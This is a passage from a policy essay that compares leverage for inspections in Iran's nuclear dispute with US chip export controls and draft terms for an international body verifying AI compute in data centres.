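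Iran called the cancellation a clear violation of point 10, as Business Standard's *Clear violation of MoU* reports, and accused the United States of breaking other terms through Israel's operations in Lebanon. Point 10 did require waivers until sanctions ended, and made no exception for bad behaviour. The United States could reply that Iran had promised safe passage for ships and an end to military operations. The two governments had agreed in principle to set up a monitoring body, but no neutral judge had the power to decide who had broken the memorandum first.

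Neither accusation concerned inspectors, but their access depended on a final deal, which depended on peace in Lebanon and safe passage through the strait. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) notes that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said Israel was not bound by the memorandum. A government outside the bargain could therefore wreck it without dealing with the IAEA.

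The reversal also made future offers less valuable. In The National's *Why Iran's limited economic relief was easy come, easy go* (2026), the sanctions lawyer Farhad Alavi predicts that such unpredictability will keep many potential customers away. The former Treasury official Alex Zerden contrasts this unpredictability with the steady dismantling of sanctions on Syria. Buyers will not sign long contracts if they expect a licence to be withdrawn, so Iran would gain less from the next licence even if the United States kept it in force.

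The 60 days ended without a final deal.

### Iran sets the price

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the day before Israel's attack, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any new penalty. The previous referral, in 2006, led to Security Council sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council had already restored those sanctions before the 2026 referral, so it had much less left to threaten Iran with.

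Access shrank further during the autumn. In June, inspectors could still visit the Bushehr power station and four facilities in Tehran, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran. In November, Grossi said that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, as The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reports.

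Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believed that more than 200 kilograms remained at one site but could not check. On 13 November it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. It asked for "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

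Iran responded with its own conditions. On 15 November, Gharibabadi said the IAEA would get no access to the damaged facilities until the war had permanently ended and those conditions had been met. The Straits Times' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends* lists the release of frozen assets and sanctions relief among Iran's demands. Iran also wanted the United States to end its naval blockade.

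Fakti's *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table* describes a two-day plan proposed by Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi. The United States would meet its commitments on the first day, and Iran would open the strait and begin talks on a final deal on the second. The plan did not return inspectors to the bombed plants, so the United States would have had to make concessions to reopen the strait and then further concessions to secure inspections.

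On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, added that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks. According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, he also said that Iran had no problem with readmitting inspectors to all its sites. Two months earlier, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA had called safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible". Condemnation by the IAEA would not make the plants any safer to enter, so the new condition makes the earlier explanation harder to believe.

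The IAEA could meet only one of these demands, the one for a condemnation. Its Board had set a precedent by condemning Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but in 2026 the United States sat on the Board and was one of the attackers. Grossi could not lift the blockade, unfreeze money or end the war, so he had little to bargain with except the terms of the visits.

Western governments had a legal objection to offering sanctions relief in exchange for inspections. Iran's safeguards agreement already required it to admit inspectors, and no clause made this duty depend on sanctions. If the United States grants relief to resume inspections that Iran already owes, other states may learn that they can gain by suspending theirs. But if it refuses, the uranium remains unaccounted for. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain,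 France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in a joint statement on 19 November. The dispute was unresolved in early December.

Iran's security worries had some basis. Gharibabadi suspected that the request for access was meant to measure how well American weapons had worked, and a detailed account of the damage would help someone planning another strike. Inspectors could reduce that risk by first visiting only the site believed to hold more than 200 kilograms, counting and sealing the containers, and leaving the damaged machinery for later.

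### Separating relief from force

The simple test in the first section can be extended to show how relief and force differ. Let p be the chance that promised relief really arrives after a state admits inspectors. As before, V is the value of the relief, q is the chance of losing it after a refusal, and C is the cost of being inspected. Let F be the damage from an attack, r the chance of an attack if the state refuses, and a the chance of an attack if it accepts. Accepting is then better when

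(p + q − 1)V + (r − a)F > C

The first term is the effect of relief and the second is the effect of force. If a government thinks it has a 50% chance of getting relief whether or not it grants access, the first term is zero, even if the offer rises from $30 billion to $300 billion. A threat likewise has no effect if the state expects to be bombed either way, because r and a are then equal.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in the autumn of 2002, after the risk of being attacked for refusing them had risen sharply while the terms of sanctions relief had hardly changed. In 2013, nobody offered to lift sanctions on Syria, yet its government gave up most of its chemical weapons. Both governments had reason to believe that cooperation would at least postpone an attack.

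Actual attacks had the opposite effect. Iraq kept inspectors out after the bombing of December 1998, and Iran shut them out of its enrichment plants after the attacks of June 2025. An attack raises C, because inspectors' reports can reveal what survived. It can also raise the state's estimate of a, especially if the attacker strikes during negotiations. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran two days before a planned round of American-Iranian talks.

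The case that sanctions relief secured access is strongest for Iran between 2016 and 2021. No attack was imminent when Iran accepted the 2015 deal, although the United States and Israel had kept the option open. Inspectors gained wider access when relief began and lost it after relief ended. The Arms Control Association makes a similar case for the future in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, arguing that military attacks cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb and that a verifiable deal with clear benefits has the best chance of success.

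The association campaigns for negotiated arms control, so its preference is unsurprising, but the record on access supports that preference. No inspector entered Iran's enrichment plants in the 18 months after the first bombing, despite renewed sanctions and a second war. This does not show whether better sanctions relief would have succeeded, because the United States could unilaterally cancel any offer Iran received after 2018.

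## What states could withhold to open AI data centres to inspection

Few countries can make the chips that train large AI models, so most governments that want them have to buy them, and the seller can set terms. Iran, by contrast, could already enrich its own uranium by the time outside powers bargained with it over inspectors. The United States has set terms on chip sales for years, mainly to keep computing power from China. No state has yet used such terms to secure access for international inspectors, but the American record shows how other governments respond when a supplier asks to check where its technology went.

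### How inspectors could count compute

The hardware that trains an AI model is harder to hide than the model itself, which is a set of files that someone can copy and send abroad. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The chips have serial numbers, so inspectors could check the chips in a data centre against the sellers' records. The largest sites also need electricity substations and cooling plants that show up in satellite images.

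American regulators measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). In the definition given by National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this is the chip's peak rate of operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP

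Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. An American rule that took effect in November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million, which works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100 chips

A cluster of that size is small. Its 95 servers draw roughly 1 megawatt in total, while in 2025 the United States advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips are enough. Inspectors could not tell such a cluster from an ordinary computer room by satellite, so they would need import records, electricity data and the right to look inside.

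Inspectors also need to know whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Counting the chips doesn't show this, and companies guard the records that would.

### What governments could make conditional

The United States is in the strongest position to withhold chips. Nvidia and its main Western rivals are American, and American export law covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Control of chipmaking machines is spread across more countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and Japanese and American companies supply other essential equipment. These machines need servicing and spare parts, so their makers keep some influence after delivery.

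Investment rules already provide for site visits. When a foreign company buys into a sensitive American business, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can approve the deal on condition that officials or an outside auditor may inspect the premises. The European Union attaches a similar condition to entry to its market. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. That power covers only the model, so a government that wanted inspectors to enter the data centre would have to add a further condition.

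| Support | Who controls it | Main weakness as a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States, with Taiwan and South Korea as manufacturers | Buyers keep the chips they already have |
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Matters only to countries that want to make chips |
| Cloud access | Owners of data centres, many of them American, and their governments | Customers can split their work among providers |
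| Investment | Governments that screen deals, and the investors themselves | Ends if the investor loses interest |
| Market entry | European Union, United States, China and other large markets | Consumers lose the product too |
| Money or endorsement for a new body | Any government | Little effect on a state that does not want the body |

### China and the 60-day clock

The clearest evidence comes from a US policy of October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, sends officials abroad for end-use checks, which are physical inspections of exports (Axelrod, 2023). In China, these officials depend on the Ministry of Commerce to arrange their visits, and when the policy was issued, the ministry had arranged none for more than two years.

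On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced a penalty for such delays. If a government does not enable a check within 60 days of a request, BIS may put the unchecked company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days without a completed check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American technology. The rule, as Export Compliance Daily (2022) quotes it, applies to a "sustained lack of cooperation by the host government". Even a company that has done nothing wrong then has good reason to press its government to let the inspectors in.

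China responded quickly. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, the second period began on the day of the announcement for companies already on the Unverified List, so the first deadline fell on 6 December. That same week, BIS head Alan Estevez spoke of a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). After checks in late 2022, BIS took 25 of 28 entities off the list (Shepardson, 2023).

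American officials completed more than 90 end-use checks in China in about seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Axelrod (2023) told a House subcommittee in December that they had completed over 130 in the year after the announcement. Caixin Global (2024) still put the total at more than 130 at the end of January, so either visits had slowed once the backlog was cleared or officials were repeating an old figure.

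The threat probably persuaded the ministry to cooperate, and the end of China's Covid lockdowns made it practical to visit so many companies. Axelrod dated the better cooperation from the end of the lockdowns, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). But Estevez had noticed the change before China announced the end of most of its restrictions on 7 December 2022.

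Russia faced the same policy and continued to block checks, so BIS moved some Russian companies to the Entity List that December. The United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia had little to gain by allowing the checks.

Even in China the threat did not always work. Kurland (2024) told a Senate committee that in 2023 BIS put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List because nobody had scheduled their checks in time. The totals also cover all kinds of American goods, so they do not show how many visits concerned AI chips. An official who sees a server in its rack can confirm where it is that day, but not who used it over the internet the week before.

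Still, the policy had advantages that many of the conditions on Iraq and Iran lacked. The Chinese ministry could comply without anyone else's help, everyone could tell whether a visit had taken place, and a company that passed could get off the list within weeks.

### Site visits in exchange for chips

In 2024 BIS offered foreign data centres more generous terms through the Data Center Validated End-User programme. A company that passed a security review could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return it had to keep records, report to BIS and agree to let American officials review its sites for compliance.

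The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made such terms much more valuable. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), it gave most countries a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Governments that made satisfactory security commitments to the United States could receive up to twice that. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule also split the validated programme in two. American and some allied companies could seek permission to build around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries. Companies elsewhere could seek permission for named locations.

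The second kind of permission could let a company in a country such as India or the United Arab Emirates obtain more than six times the default allocation for its whole country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). That is roughly 300,000 H100s. Few governments or companies would turn down that many chips to keep American officials out of their data centres.

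Nobody found out whether they would have accepted, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies. In November 2026 it also abolished the data-centre programme, though an older validated end-user programme for other exports remains. The United States gave up an existing way to trade chips for site visits and got nothing from other governments in return.

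### The rule of November 2026

The replacement relies much more on paperwork. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, deals with companies that cannot buy advanced chips but can rent time on them abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo.

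If a Malaysian data centre rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, the total is about 11.1 million TPP and this control does not require a licence. If the customer instead rents 400 chips at each of two linked sites, the total is about 12.7 million and the supplier needs one. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use also requires a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

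Suppliers must collect information on how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or apply for a licence, so a data centre that withholds information risks losing its supply of chips.

The US licence requirements for remote access to computing power fall well short of a right of inspection. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes duties to screen customers, notify buyers and obtain licences, but no power to enter a building. BIS can still request an ordinary end-use check, and it could make a visit a condition of an individual licence. Private contracts may go further. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules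 For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to include audit rights in their contracts, which would let commercial auditors examine records that international inspectors have no right to see.

For some countries, BIS assesses the government as well as the buyer. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS will consider how well each country coordinates with it on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates is also subject to a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities.

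BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. This condition is much vaguer than the 60-day deadline, because a government can prove that it arranged a visit but would struggle to prove that it does not tolerate evasion. A national register might help. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An international inspectorate could use the same records if Malaysia agreed to share them.

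A buyer headquartered in the United States is exempt from the new licence requirement for the five countries, as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report giving the destination, the number of chips and their TPP. The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States.

The rule may not survive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised companies that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service. The firm doubts that BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule, because Congress has not passed a bill that would have extended BIS's powers to remote access. BIS also maintains that an older control already applied to data centres used mainly by Chinese companies, and asks those in breach to report themselves. Data centre operators that relied on the earlier advice may reasonably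 wonder whether obeying today's rules will keep them supplied.

### When a home government closes access

Companies can show their work to foreign experts only while their own government allows it. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and tries to examine them before release. The Trump administration asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before they were public. It had reversed that request by 11 October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

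The newspaper described a request, which is weaker than a legal order, but companies that need export licences and government contracts have good reason to comply with even an informal request from Washington. The institute's early access depends on the developers' cooperation, so Britain had no treaty right to invoke against the American government.

States could close data centres to inspectors even more easily. A developer can give testers access to a model over the internet, but a foreign inspector has to cross a border, and only the state can admit her. A promise of access from Microsoft or Alibaba would therefore mean little unless the American or Chinese government had also agreed to let inspectors in.

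### Who supports an international body

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Norway and Finland have called for the control of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed their call by 20 November. Seventeen states and ten AI developers supported a separate call from a summit hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

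These numbers measure concern about AI better than support for inspection, because a government with no large data centres gives up almost nothing by signing. The Commission's signature matters more because the Commission already enforces rules on companies that want to sell AI in the European market.

The United Nations and Barbados planned a special summit in Bridgetown on 23 November to discuss a framework for managing AI risks. The framework, proposed by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, would include independent oversight. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said beforehand that it was "not a treaty" and not regulation, but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. The organisers excluded military uses of AI from the discussions and planned no negotiated outcome. Such a framework could help governments train inspectors and agree on methods,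 but it could not oblige a state to open a data centre.

The United States was to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts. Washington has been hostile to international control of AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The administration's new AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, but this does not help foreign inspectors.

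China has been more receptive to new institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised cooperation and wider access to AI, and supporting such a body would not commit China to inspections. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks could help prepare for inspections, but until inspections begin, each side knows only what the other chooses to disclose.

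### States that import chips

A condition on chips is most likely to work on a state that must import them. By the test used for earlier bargains, such a state accepts inspectors when qV, the chance of losing the support times its value, exceeds C, the cost of inspection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a South-East Asian government values its next purchase of chips at $2 billion, sees a 70% chance of losing the chips if it refuses inspection, and puts the cost of inspection at $500 million. Its expected loss from refusing is $1.4 billion, so it accepts.

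The government's answer may change if the data centres depend on Chinese customers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* links rising chip imports in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to Chinese demand for rented computing power. If inspection drove those customers away and the lost business raised C to $1.6 billion, the government would refuse.

The US exemption for American companies also weakens the threat. Suppose American owners would bring 60% of the chips to the country whatever its government decided, so that only $800 million of supply depended on the decision. With q still at 70%, qV falls to $560 million, barely more than the original cost of inspection. To secure access for inspectors this way, Washington would have to apply the condition to American-owned data centres too.

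A supplier cannot withhold chips it has already sold. It might ask for them back, and chips are far easier to ship than a used reactor, but they are also easy to hide. Old chips matter less as better ones appear. A B300 has about 3.4 times the total processing performance of an H100, so if a country with 100,000 H100s buys 50,000 B300s, the new chips provide 63% of its total. A supplier could make each delivery depend on inspectors' access to all the buyer's chips, including the old ones, much as nuclear suppliers came to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material. This would work less well against a government that only wanted to keep running a dangerous model it already had, because the old chips might be enough.

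Importers may also object that national checks serve the country that sends the inspectors. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, and its purpose is to protect American restrictions. Under these terms, a Malaysian data centre that serves a large Chinese customer attracts attention, but one that trains a dangerous model for an American customer may not. Malaysia also learns nothing about data centres in the United States.

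A supplier could answer this objection by requiring buyers to accept international inspectors, as nuclear exporters do with IAEA safeguards. The importer would then have a say in how the inspectorate worked. The supplier would lose some control, because the inspectors might spend their time on risks that Washington cares about less than Chinese access to chips. The United States has shown no sign that it would accept this.

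### China

China's answer would depend heavily on what the inspectors could see. A visit to one buyer of American goods does Beijing little harm, and the threat of Entity List restrictions was enough to secure many such visits. Inspecting the data centres that train China's best models would put commercial and military secrets at risk, so C would be far higher.

The United States has already refused to sell China its best chips. The chance that China goes without them if it rejects inspection is therefore close to 1, and what matters is p, the chance that they would really arrive if it agreed. Without any threat of force, the extended test used for sanctions relief then becomes

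pV > C

American policy gives China reason to doubt that p is high. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and a few months later allowed them again. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for more powerful chips. The conditions published in the Federal Register limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what its maker shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and required the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access. Ten months later BIS tightened the rules on renting chips in third countries. Given these changes, a Chinese official defending an inspection agreement could not promise that chip supplies would continue.

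China has also tried to reduce its reliance on American chips. In September 2025, according to press reports, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, and the government supports Huawei and other domestic chip designers. If these designers succeed, a threat to withhold American chips will put less pressure on China. Huawei could also sell to other countries, giving them the kind of second supplier that weakened conditions on nuclear trade.

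China's chipmakers still want advanced manufacturing equipment, which the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could offer in return for inspectors' access to China's data centres. But the equipment would help China do without foreign chips, so the suppliers would have less bargaining power later. Spare parts and servicing would be a safer offer, since the suppliers could stop providing them if China closed its data centres to inspectors again.

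Domestic production would also deprive inspectors of evidence. TSMC and Nvidia, both based outside China, have records of how many chips TSMC makes for Nvidia and how many are sold. If a Chinese factory made chips for Huawei instead, inspectors would need access to the factory as well as the data centres. Otherwise they could count every chip in the buildings they knew about and still miss many stored elsewhere.

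### The United States

The United States, the chief supplier of AI chips, would also have to accept inspection. It has more AI compute than any other country, and its companies develop many of the most capable models. A body that inspected only chip importers would miss much of the work that concerns the states behind the Norwegian and Finnish call.

The nuclear system accepted such an imbalance, since five countries kept their weapons while asking others to admit inspectors. Its main aim was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. That arrangement would suit an inspectorate for advanced AI less well, because the first dangerous model might well come from a country that already led the field.

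Few other states could force Washington to agree. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands provide manufacturing, memory chips and machines that American companies need, but all three rely on the United States for security, so their threats would not be very credible. China has more leverage. In 2025 it announced wide restrictions on exports of rare earths, which many industries need, and then suspended them as part of a trade truce. But if China uses such a threat to win lower tariffs or easier export controls, it cannot easily use the same threat to win access to data centres as well.

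The European Union could make access to its market depend on inspection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Washington valued that market at $100 billion for its AI companies but saw only a 10% chance that Europe would exclude them. It would then accept inspection only if it expected inspection to cost less than $10 billion. A low estimate of that chance would be reasonable, because European businesses use American AI and cloud services every day and Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

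China's consent to inspection may be the only thing valuable enough to persuade the United States to open its own AI data centres. If American officials fear a secret Chinese training programme, V includes the chance to check for one. China would be very unlikely to admit inspectors while the United States refused them, so q would be close to 1. Washington could reduce C through managed access, for example by starting with commercial data centres and keeping inspectors away from the models. The 2022 policy gave China no right to visit American companies in return, but Beijing is unlikely to accept one-way inspection of the data centres that train its best models.

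## Drafting terms for a body that monitors AI compute

If the United States and China agreed to admit inspectors to their data centres, the agreement would have to specify what the inspectors could count, read and take home. Several research groups have published designs since 2024, but most of their work concerns how to detect violations. An agreement would also need terms on matters that caused trouble in Iraq and Iran, such as who may refuse an inspector and who pays the inspectors.

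### What inspectors could check

The body would need to know how many advanced chips each country has and where they are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether data centres are doing their declared work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about the hardware.

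| Question | What inspectors could do now | What needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Compare serial numbers with sales records, read electricity meters | Chips that prove where they are |
| Large training runs | Check cables and power records, interview staff | Devices that analyse traffic between chips without revealing its content |
| Declared use | Rerun a sample of jobs, if the owner shows them the code and data | The same test inside sealed computers that both sides trust |

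Cables are useful evidence of whether a data centre can train AI models, because training splits one job among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. With the methods of 2025, this requires much faster connections than using existing models to answer customers' questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that slow cables could therefore limit a data centre to running existing models.

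Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a chip could prove its location by how quickly it answers a coded message. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 1,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims would take about 10 milliseconds longer. The owner can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive early.

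Methods that rely on people are closest to ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that whistleblowers and staff interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably evade the technical devices until research has advanced substantially.

### Four designs

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty. The institute is an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty measures a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and bans runs above 10²⁴, slightly less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier report from the institute, calls such thresholds a proxy, because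 the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on safety itself.

The draft treaty would give inspectors very wide access. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared building and be monitored continuously. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

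It is weaker on suspected secret sites. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agreed by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's own Executive Council vote to stop it.

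The draft requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If France joined, a French data centre would in effect open its records to both countries. The draft has no clause on inspectors' immunity. Only council members would pay assessed contributions, so if two members paid equal shares, either could halve the budget by withholding its share.

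Baker and colleagues describe techniques that many different agreements could use. They consider data centres that run thousands of chips for months, and propose six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips, which would record what they do
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

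A complete version of any one of the six layers could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat safely. The paper's summary discusses in detail how to keep models and code confidential, but does not cover inspectors' immunities or dues. It suggests possible funders for the missing research, including government AI institutes and philanthropists.

Belfield would build an International AI Agency in five phases. National institutes would first test advanced models, then share their methods, agree on standards at summits and begin remote monitoring. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the last phase. He notes that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. His inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check only a random selection of racks (server cabinets). Only countries that the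 agency had found compliant could import advanced chips. The five phases do not specify inspectors' immunities or who would pay them.

Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. That would make the agency easier to set up, but the agency could not tell Washington what China is training, which is Washington's main concern.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, examines the prior question of whether states could verify an agreement at all. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons would face severe political challenges, which is a good reason to limit an inspectorate's job to data centres. It also finds that governments can make later agreements easier by investing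 in research now.

### Who has inspected whom

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?* (April 2026), Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used it to compare 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. They recorded who carried out each inspection and whether each agreement had two parties or more than two.

In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements among three or more states, the parties inspected each other under 53% of the 38 mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected them under 26%, and an existing outside body did so under 21%. International bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, though they ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms.

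In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the same database, though they count 33 treaties. They found that international bodies used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of things like power use and chip exports, with site visits as a backstop.

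The figures are based on what agreements provided for and don't measure how well those provisions worked. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, but no member has ever requested one. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent of one another, because one treaty can account for many of them, and several of the best-known treaties were negotiated between the United States and the Soviet Union. With only 13 challenge mechanisms, a few different coding decisions could change the result.

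It is also unclear whether an AI agreement would be more like those among many states, where precedent favours an international inspectorate, or those between two rivals, where precedent favours letting them inspect each other. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is open to every country, but American and Chinese inspectors would approve each large training run.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also acknowledge that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They add that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their procedures much more often than the OPCW does.

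### Tools from the IAEA

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for use with AI. She considers how complex each would be, whether it would need cooperation between states, who would want it and how soon it could start. She works through three in detail.

She rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies come second. She gives a low rating to a complete inventory of each data centre's hardware, because no organisation has the power to demand one. The inventory would be modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants send to the IAEA.

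An inspectorate would need the inventory most, since it gives inspectors something to check. Krawec's low rating reflects the lack of a treaty more than any difficulty in counting chips. Belfield suggests a chip registry could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

Krawec also recommends comparing information from different sources, as the IAEA does. If an operator declares 5,000 chips at a data centre but the electricity bill is consistent with 9,000, inspectors know to investigate that site.

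### Declarations and visits

No government has proposed the terms below. They combine the published designs with the experience of earlier inspectorates, and their numbers are starting points for negotiation.

> Each member shall declare every site whose AI chips have more capacity than 1,000 H100s, and list the chips' serial numbers, the network equipment and the power supply. Linked sites count as one. Members shall update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They shall declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before it begins.

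The limit of 1,000 chips is a compromise between what would be dangerous and what inspectors could find. A limit far below what inspectors can detect would mostly burden honest owners. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A hidden site just under the limit would be slow. If the owner of 1,000 H100s ran them at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, an optimistic assumption, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

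10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁸ seconds, or 3.2 years

That margin would shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years the hidden site could match the same model in about 130 days. Members would therefore need to review both thresholds annually.

The main alternative is the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty. It leaves a much larger margin, but 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers, so the limit would apply to many universities and small companies.

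> Inspectors shall visit each declared site four times a year and may also come at 24 hours' notice. Any member may request a visit to an undeclared site. The host shall admit the team within 24 hours unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against the visit.

An operator can erase a computer's records in hours, so AI inspectors need to arrive sooner than chemical inspectors. The power company keeps its own electricity records, so those would survive.

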